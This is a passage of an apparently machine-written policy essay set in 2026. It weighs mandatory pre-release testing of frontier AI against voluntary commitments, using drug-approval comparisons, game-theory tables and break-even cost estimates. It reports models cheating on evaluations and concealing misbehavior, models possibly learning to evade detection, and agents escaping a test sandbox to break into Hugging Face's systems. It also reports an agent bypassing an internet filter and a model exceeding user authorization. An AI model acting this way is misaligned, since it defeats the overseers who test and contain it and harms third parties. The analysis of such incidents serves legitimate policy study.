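The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If a law had required special safeguards for models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under the first method and covered under the other two.

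A model that finds the answer key to a programming test has not shown that it can write the program, so counting this as a success exaggerates its programming ability. But getting around restrictions is a skill that a hacker would value, so counting it as a failure may understate the danger.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This approach is reasonable for a typical model, but a regulator could not rely on the trend to identify a model that breaks it, which is the case critics of light-touch regulation worry about most.

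METR also saw the model cheat and conceal misbehavior. It found this somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar incidents and would probably notice worse ones. If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR says that telling the two apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in a traditional pre-release test.

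In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He expects mandatory tests to have only a small chance of catching the worst dangers, because an AI able to kill everyone could also fool its testers. This is a strong argument against relying on tests for superintelligence, but it is weaker for current models, whose misbehavior is still often easy to see. He still considers tests for dangerous abilities one of the better forms of weak regulation.

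The evaluation also had limits that a law could remove. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could require evaluators to report directly to the government, as the FRONTIER Act would. That would make the results more independent, but it would not make the time horizon easier to measure.

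### Why drug approval may be a poor model

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA extensively, compares frontier AI with drugs in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preliminary draft. Under approval regulation, as he defines it, a regulator requires a firm to experiment with a new product and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may sell it. This works for drugs because the regulator knows what the product is, who is responsible for it and which harms to look for, and can see the experiments. Carpenter doubts that these conditions hold for frontier AI.

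Testing AI models before release is difficult partly because they are **hard to define as products**. A drug is a particular molecule, and the thousands of patients in a trial all receive the same one. But a user can cheaply adapt an AI model, so lawmakers must decide which adaptations count as new products. If they include too many, inspectors will miss dangers because they have too little time for each product, but if they include too few, dangerous versions will go unreviewed. Carpenter adds that models may eventually build other models, which would make the number of products grow even faster.

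Carpenter is more concerned about deep uncertainty. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they can count cases and calculate the risk, but medicine took a century or more to reach this point. An insurer also needs to know how often an accident happens and how much it costs. Nobody has such figures for AI catastrophes, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. The numbers in the example of 1,000 models are invented. Carpenter suggests that regulators write detailed scenarios of harms that have never happened, much as armed forces conduct war games. He also warns them not to impose the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

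The third difficulty is that **production is hard to observe**. A laboratory can train an AI model without telling anyone, whereas a new medicine is difficult to sell secretly, partly because doctors and insurers deal only with approved products. Even for drugs, regulators struggle to enforce testing once a product is on sale. Carpenter cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to do further studies.

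Some of these difficulties have shrunk since Carpenter wrote in January 2024. He thought approval regulation would be more feasible if a few large companies dominated the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and forecasts that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Few companies can afford that, and projects of this size are hard to hide, though people can still easily adapt open-weight models in secret.

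Testers have also made some harms easier to measure. Carpenter compares AI tests to the surrogate endpoints that the FDA accepts for many cancer drugs, where a shrinking tumor stands in for longer survival. AISI's simulated attacks serve a similar purpose, since nobody can ethically measure how much damage a model would do to real companies. But doctors still argue about whether drugs approved this way help patients, and there is even less evidence on how well a simulated attack predicts a real one.

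Carpenter leaves open the possibility of requiring approval for AI, as the US does for drugs. Under a 1906 law, the US government could inspect drugs and remove them only after they went on sale. In 1938 it gained the power to review their safety beforehand, and in 1962 Congress required proof of effectiveness. Carpenter suggests that an AI regulator could learn what to measure from registration and incident reports before it tries to approve anything. This is a good argument for the disclosure laws that several states have passed. The argument is weaker if the first serious incident is a catastrophe, and Carpenter acknowledges that the most severe harms might be hard to recover from.

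### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models with reduced safeguards, and they escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated.

A rule that applied only at release would have come too late, because the harm occurred while OpenAI was still testing. More testing would not necessarily have helped. Testers often have to remove a model's safeguards and ask it to attempt something dangerous to find the limits of what it can do. A law that requires more such tests makes accidents more likely unless it also requires secure places to run them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a subject that needs more research.

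Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that the models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models pursued the goal OpenAI had given them, and that people were at fault for reducing the safeguards and isolating the models inadequately. They conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies contain and deploy models rather than from the models' abilities, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release. They are right about who was responsible, but ability matters too, since a weaker model in the same environment would probably not have found a way out.

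### Repeated testing and wider margins

Supporters of mandatory evaluation can answer that nobody needs to rely on a single test. In the example with 50 dangerous models, a second, equally accurate test would make a large difference if its errors were independent of the first one's. Regulators could also use one stricter test that treats a model as dangerous well before it reaches the level they fear. The table is based on the assumption that such a test would catch 96% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 30% of safe ones.

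| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10 | 95 |
| Two tests, block if either flags the model | 2 | About 181 |
| Two tests, block only if both flag it | 18 | About 10 |
| One stricter test | 2 | 285 |

The second rule catches as many dangerous models as the stricter test and blocks about 100 fewer safe ones. But this assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is optimistic. A model that recognizes one test will probably recognize a similar one, and if both tests miss the same models, the second adds nothing. Having a different organization run the second test with different methods is therefore better than having the first organization repeat its own test.

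Regulators can also repeat tests over time. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, suggests that substantial retraining or a capability jump should trigger a new review of an AI agent's compliance with the law. If applied to frontier models generally, this would address improvements by the developer but do much less about those made by users of open-weight models, whom the regulator cannot see.

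Tests could also become more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared how often the model misbehaved in these replies with how often it did so after release. For types of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, their method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. A conventional test made of difficult prompts covered only some of these types, and on those it was right 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 92% for the new method. The models' tendency to treat a conversation as a test was also about the same in the simulations as in real use.

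The method still badly underestimated one kind of misbehavior, called calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Across all 20 types of misbehavior, the predictions were on average no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and real use, which engineers might be able to fix.

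Even a perfect simulation would seldom reveal a rare catastrophe. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. If one in 100 million involved serious help with a weapon, a sample of that size would have about a 1.3% chance of including one. The researchers say conventional stress tests are still needed for rare and severe risks.

A safety margin deals better with measurement error, but it may have to be very wide. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 24 times its lowest. If time horizons double every four months, a 24-fold increase takes about 18 months, so a regulator whose margin covered that whole range would have to act about 18 months before models became dangerous. Banning a model that early would be very hard to justify, but requiring more tests or limiting its most powerful features would be acceptable. A margin gives no protection against a model that completely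 conceals an ability, because its score would be below any threshold.

### Placing the burden of proof on developers

When a test result is unclear, a rule that lets a developer release a model unless the government shows it is dangerous puts the risk on the public. The law could instead require the developer to make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer whose model had time horizon estimates ranging from 11 to over 270 hours would then have to find better evidence or accept restrictions.

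Companies have sometimes accepted this burden voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This approach gives the developer, which knows the model best, a reason to improve the tests. If safeguards were required only when tests found a danger, a developer may benefit from weak tests.

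But even with the burden shifted, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviors, according to the report. No frontier model could pass if a regulator demanded such assurances, and a regulator that accepted weaker ones would have to judge which were good enough. The report also found no established way to check a developer's own decision about which risks to accept.

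Because a safety case applies to a particular use, a developer can argue for a limited release when it cannot justify a general one. It is much easier to show that a model is safe with 50 customers whose identities the developer has checked than with everyone on the internet. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

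### Duties that begin before release

Placing the burden of proof on developers would not have protected Hugging Face if that burden applied only once OpenAI wanted to sell the model. A law could instead impose duties as soon as a company starts to train a powerful model or use it internally. These could include protecting the model from theft, testing it only in secure environments, monitoring its actions and reporting accidents promptly. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but mostly through periodic summaries and emergency orders.

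In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků calls testing before deployment "necessary but not sufficient". He points out that a dangerous model exists inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it, so someone could steal it or an employee could release it by accident. He also expects future agents to keep learning while people use them, which would make it unclear when training ends and deployment begins. He wants governments to require safety guarantees before development starts and to decide in advance which systems are too risky to build.

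His argument for starting earlier is convincing, but requiring guarantees before development would make the measurement problem worse. Testers struggle to judge a finished model, and before training they can test only smaller models, whose abilities are a poor guide to those of a larger one. A ban on building a certain kind of system would also have to define that system before anyone knew what it could do. Such a ban might be justified if the possible harm were extreme, but test results could not be the main reason for it.

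Containment duties depend much less on accurate tests. An inspector can check whether a test environment has an outside connection, who can turn off the safeguards and whether anyone is watching the agents, without knowing the model's time horizon. These checks would address the failure at Hugging Face more directly than any other response. The inspector would have to try to break the isolation as well as read about it, because OpenAI believed its environment was secure.

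## Whether voluntary testing is enough

OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, without an inspector's order. Defenders of light-touch regulation can cite this as evidence that developers do not need a legal duty to be careful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that current tests have much force, but agrees that the major laboratories already run them before release and that it would be insane not to. Most of these companies also share models with the government, and Anthropic held Mythos back when it found the model dangerous.

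Developers have selfish reasons to test their models. A company whose model helped to disable a power grid would lose customers, investors and perhaps its freedom to operate, long before any court ruled. Developers can also change their tests the day they notice a new danger. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord 17 days after Dario Amodei published his September essay, whereas the European Union took two years to start enforcing its AI Act.

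### What the voluntary system consists of

The June executive order is the most detailed part of the voluntary system. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier draft would have asked developers for 90 days of access to their models (Defense One, 2026, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*), but the order he signed on June 2 asks for no more than 30 days.

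Under the order (Executive Office of the President, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom it can choose with officials' help, so the government may see a model well before the public does. But the order expressly does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model the NSA reviewed earlier, could therefore decline to submit it, or could submit it, learn that it was dangerous and release it anyway. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify for review.

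The order does more for defenders. It sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These measures could ease the shortage of patches that limited Project Glasswing.

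Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Outsiders have found it harder to assess. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, wrote in August that many details of the process remained confidential. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework. It makes sense to keep the benchmark itself secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on a published one, but that is not a reason to keep the procedure secret.

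CAISI's testing agreements date back to August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. These gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements can cover dangers other than hacking, but they give the government no power to delay a launch.

The newest part is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of controls:

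1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, and for hacking that nobody intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training, which gives it one advantage over a rule that begins at release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the wording on hacking to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. But the accord creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, as the National Law Review article explains. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers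 requires the company to wait for them before releasing a model.

The accord also does not specify what an auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore shop for an auditor, and a careful one may cost more, take longer and find more problems. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones.

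Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open. A public promise can also have some legal force, because the FTC can act against deceptive claims. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might face a case, but it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls.

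### A game between two companies

Critics of the voluntary system argue that competition can make even careful companies skip precautions that they would all prefer to take.

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a model. Each can test it thoroughly, which delays the release, or skip the tests and start selling at once. The payoffs in the table are invented, with A's listed first in each cell.

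| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| **A skips** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 10 by skipping, because it reaches customers first. If B skips, A gets 2 by testing and 4 by skipping. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping, and B is in the same position. So they both skip and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if they had both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

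Suppose a law imposes a penalty of 5 on any company that skips testing. Testing is then worth more than skipping whether the rival tests (6 against 5) or skips (2 against −1). Both companies therefore test, neither pays the penalty, and each ends up with 6 instead of 4, before counting any benefit to the public.

The penalty has to exceed 4, which is what a company gains by skipping when its rival tests. If the regulator catches only half of the companies that skip, the penalty has to exceed 8.

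### What the result depends on

A defender of light-touch regulation can reply that the payoffs leave out the fear of disaster. Suppose skipping the tests adds a 1% chance of an accident in which the company would lose 500. The expected loss is 5, the same as the penalty, so both companies would test without a law. This is the strongest form of the light-touch argument, but it depends on each company's estimate of the risk. A company that puts the chance at 0.2% expects to lose only 1 and would again do better by skipping, so the most optimistic company would be the most likely to skip.

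Reputation could also change the payoffs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's good practices. He says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. In the game, both companies would test if the reputational reward for testing were more than 4. With a reward of 3, a company would test if its rival skipped, since testing would be worth 5 rather than 4, but would skip if its rival tested, since skipping would be worth 10 rather than 9. One company would therefore test and gain a reputation for safety, while the other skipped testing and took its customers.

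Repetition can also keep companies testing. Developers release new models every few months, so A can test for as long as B does and stop for good once B skips. By skipping, B would gain 4 in one round (10 instead of 6) and lose 2 in every later round (4 instead of 6). Skipping is not worthwhile if B values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before it. But A has to be able to see whether B really tested, which is a good reason to have outside evaluators even without a law. Repetition also helps only if no single round decides the race. A company that expects its next model to speed up all its later research may treat even a short lead as permanent and so have little fear of retaliation.

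A rival outside the law's reach is a more serious problem for supporters of binding rules. Suppose B is a foreign company and only A faces the penalty. B skips testing, and A still tests because 2 is better than −1. Without the law, each company would have got 4, but now A gets 2 and B gets 10. This is Trump's objection that limits would help China. The public gets one tested model instead of none, but more of the market goes to the untested one.

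A government can partly solve this by requiring tests of every company that sells in its market, as the European Union does. If B would lose more than 4 by being shut out of that market, B will test too. The method does not work against a company that publishes its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

Some companies test voluntarily, although the game, taken literally, predicts that none would. Running tests costs little for a company of OpenAI's size. Delaying a launch or stopping a training run because of the results costs far more, so those decisions are a better guide to how strong the pressure is.

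### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI made several such decisions in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported. On August 18, it announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

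OpenAI's September pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

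On September 28, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what users authorized. This is the best evidence for the voluntary system, since the company's own tests found a problem and it gave up the launch, whereas a company in the two-player game would have released the model.

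The decision cost OpenAI less than it might seem, since it could still sell the previous Astra. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after Hugging Face, with a Senate investigation and the FTC's inquiry under way. Defenders of light-touch regulation could say existing law was working as intended, because it made the company fear the consequences of another accident. But critics could argue that this supports having penalties, since the company became careful when it feared them.

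The August pauses are weaker evidence, because they followed a real attack on another company. They also show the limits of letting the developer decide. OpenAI chose how long to pause and when its safeguards were good enough. About three weeks after it restarted its largest run, another agent got past its controls. An outside inspector might have made the same mistake, but would not have had its own product to release.

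### Pledges with exceptions for competition

Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once went further than any of these pauses by committing the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor and Transformer reported.

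Anthropic's stated reason was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

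This is the position of a company that gets 2 by testing while its rival gets 10. The reasoning is sound, but it leaves the pledge weakest when competition is closest. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos within weeks, so a significant lead may be rare. But Anthropic remained cautious about releases after dropping a promise to stop development. It withheld Mythos from general release less than two months after it revised the policy.

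OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a similar exception. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the decision publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

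A pause is easier to accept if rivals pause too. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to get developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous abilities. Developers could pause under public pressure alone, agree among themselves to pause, or hire a single auditor and all pause if any model fails. Fourth, the law could require them to run the tests and pause if a model fails. Anthropic's old pledge was close to the first option, and nothing compelled other developers to follow it.

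In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or pause together, Quartz (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes the proposal as a request that the industry agree on a way to slow down before it needs one.

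### Why some developers want binding rules

If both companies in the game would rather both test than both skip testing, each has a reason to ask for a law that binds them equally. A developer can therefore want regulation out of self-interest. It can also want rules that hurt smaller competitors, as critics often accuse large companies of doing.

Amodei gives a different reason in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June: the evidence has changed. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53. He considers Mythos proof that the risks have arrived, and he now wants regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models for dangers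 in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a release, with protections against political favoritism. Anthropic's draft bill in October put part of this proposal into legal text.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and asked companies to slow down how quickly they improve their models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a group, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed first embedding outside evaluators in each company, then coordinating among democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors that agree to delay products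 risk violating antitrust law.

OpenAI moved in the same direction. In June, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed a national framework based on state safety laws, with CAISI as the main federal institution. On September 9, the company's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

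These statements mix requests to governments with promises the companies made about themselves.

| Statement | Asked of government | Promised by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Mandatory outside tests and a power to block releases | Money to support Anthropic's policy proposals |
| Amodei, September | Make other companies accept embedded evaluators; support coordination at home and abroad | Ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators |
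| Lehane, September | Mandatory rules based on ability, with independent assessment and incident reports | Slow or stop work that OpenAI cannot make safe; monitor its models; develop standards with other laboratories |

Amodei's September essay also links to "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees. Employees can pressure their employers, but their signatures do not commit a company to anything, so the letter counts as a request.

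The companies have promised much less than they have asked the government to require. Neither company offered to let an outsider veto its releases, although Anthropic wants the government to have that power. Sam Altman pledged to match the embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* does not count as an endorsement of the full plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list. The rules would therefore require little new from OpenAI, but they could still bind a rival that does less, or OpenAI itself if it later changed its mind.

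By November, Anthropic had begun working with its embedded evaluators. Thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but writes that neither is giving them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he also wrote that complying with such a law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to go further in most areas. The point about states fits poorly with Anthropic's October draft, which would override some state laws.

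One of OpenAI's requests, which Lehane set out on September 9, was that companies should have to give prompt written notice when their models get around another organization's security during development or testing and access its protected data. OpenAI could have given such notice without a law, but it did not tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach until September 10, at least four weeks after recording it. A statutory deadline would have limited how long it could wait.

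## What binding rules would cost and who would gain power

A deadline for reporting a breach burdens a developer very little. A rule that holds back a finished model until someone has tested it is far more burdensome, because everyone who would have used the model has to wait. It also gives an official the power to decide when the wait ends. Most of the remaining arguments for light-touch regulation are about either the delay or the official's power.

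### Delay and the comparison with drugs

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow AI models to be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). Tech Policy Press reported that Trump abandoned the idea. The order he signed in June asked only for voluntary review.

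Lyons objected at the time that AI models are too unpredictable to certify. Economists who study the FDA have a different complaint, that approval keeps useful products from people who need them. Since 1962, drugmakers have had to prove that their drugs work. In 1973, Sam Peltzman compared what consumers gained from this requirement with what they lost when useful drugs never reached the market. He found a net cost similar to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions, according to Healthcare Economist.

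Later evidence comes from a series of laws, beginning in 1992, under which drug companies pay fees to fund reviewers and the FDA commits to faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Even their extreme upper bound for the harm, about 56,000 life-years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, was well below that gain.

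That result is uncertain because the method uses only approval times, withdrawal times and sales, so it would miss harm from dangerous drugs that stayed on the market (NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*). It also depends on how many deaths are attributed to Vioxx, a painkiller Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. With a high enough estimate, the net gain from faster approval becomes a net loss. Philipson has since made a much larger claim, that cutting one year from FDA review could create more than $10 trillion in value (Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*). He made it in a report for an advocacy group that wants the FDA reformed, so it is better read as an argument than as a measurement.

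The evidence on drugs is a good reason to take delay seriously, but it applies only partly to AI. A patient may have no substitute for an unapproved drug, whereas someone waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one. Drug trials take years, while the American AI Security Act would allow at most 60 days. The fee laws also sped up the FDA without taking away its power to refuse a drug, which is at least as good an argument for deadlines and well-staffed reviewers as for having no review.

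Supporters of binding rules can limit delay by covering only a few developers and letting a model go on sale if the reviewer misses its deadline. But how much time defenders need depends on the threat. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) says a few weeks might have been enough to patch important software before attackers had a model like Mythos. Vaccines, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer, so a government that relied only on holding back models to deal with biological threats would have to hold them back for a very long time. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want governments to start building those defenses now, which would also make a short review deadline more realistic.

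Londono, writing in the Washington Examiner, expects an administration that retreats from light-touch regulation now to impose harsher rules with each new model, because each will be more capable and so carry more risk. A legislature can reduce this danger by making restrictions expire unless officials justify them again, as the FRONTIER Act would do with emergency orders. It would be harder to prevent officials from gradually adding new tests.

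### What the cost estimates are worth

The most commonly cited figures come from the European Union. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the AI Act could make up 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats both figures and adds that such high costs give companies a reason to look for ways around the law.

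Neither figure is much help in estimating costs for frontier models. The 17% is an upper estimate from 2021, three years before the AI Act entered into force, and the €400,000 applies to particular kinds of system. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17% would be $170 million, which is several hundred times €400,000. There appears to be no published estimate of the cost of mandatory testing for frontier models.

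Delayed launches would probably cost these developers more than paperwork and testers' salaries. A company that spends $1 billion on a model can afford a $20 million evaluation, but it could lose much more than that by postponing the launch.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a 30-day delay costs $2 billion, and the harm that testing might prevent would cost $100 billion. The delay is worth its cost only if it reduces the probability of that harm by at least 2 percentage points, because 2% of $100 billion is $2 billion. If the harm would cost $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.2 points is enough.

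| Cost of the delay | Reduction needed for a $100 billion harm | Reduction needed for a $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| $2 billion | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| $10 billion | 10 points | 1 point |

Two percentage points is a lot for one model. A developer that released five models a year, each with a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, would cause one every ten years on average. A reduction of 0.2 points is easier to believe, but it still depends on several guesses. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing the disaster if its developer releases it without restrictions. Suppose also that testing catches 80% of dangerous models, and that restricting those models prevents half of the disasters they would have caused. Testing then reduces the probability of disaster by 0.05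 × 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2 points.

With these numbers, the rule just breaks even for a $1 trillion harm and recovers only a tenth of its cost for a $100 billion one. If dangerous models were half as common, it would cost more than it saved in both cases. Nobody has measured any of the four probabilities, so supporters and opponents of the rule can easily choose values that support their view.

The $2 billion figure is just as uncertain. Lost revenue overstates the cost to society if customers buy from a rival or start paying a month later, and understates it if the model is worth much more to its users than they pay for it. A review that ran while the developer was still preparing its launch might cause almost no delay.

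Delay also keeps a model from people who would use it for defense. David Sacks praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available while Anthropic was restricting Mythos, and wrote that GPT-5.5 might be "the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use" (Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*). If general release would let defenders prevent $1 billion of losses during the 30 days, the delay would cost $3 billion in total, and the necessary reductions would rise to 3 points and 0.3 points. Early access for defenders would prevent some of those losses, but it would do little for overlooked small organizations.

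The calculation is still useful for comparing rules. It favors covering only the models most likely to be dangerous, since covering harmless ones adds cost without reducing the risk. It also favors restricting a particular ability over holding back the whole model. A rule that falls somewhat short of breaking even may still be justified, because a society may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as a homeowner does when buying fire insurance.

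### Competition with China

Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. Someone who shares his concern can argue that US developers are only months ahead, so a month's wait for approval uses up much of their lead.

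A rule on releases would slow the sale of models much more than their development. While officials reviewed one model, its developer could train the next. If every review took 30 days, each model would come out a month late, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next. The developer would lose some revenue and user feedback, which could slow its research a little. A rule that stopped training or internal use would handicap the developer much more.

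Chinese companies would probably gain some customers. The strongest open models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a 30-day delay would shorten the lead that customers see by between a seventh and a quarter. The US armed forces wouldn't have to lose any time, because the government could use the model while testing it.

June's shutdown of Fable 5 is the nearest thing to a real test of what binding rules would cost. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports critics' argument that the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time, but there seem to be no published figures on how many customers switched. The shutdown was also more damaging than a planned review would be, because customers lost a product they were already using, without notice. The order singled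 out foreigners, who now have a good reason to prefer a supplier whose models Washington cannot shut down.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against giving up safety rules to win a race in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He says technological leads don't last, citing a fall in the performance gap between US and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He adds that good regulation often helps innovation, and that deregulation weakens security by making dangerous abilities available to adversaries.

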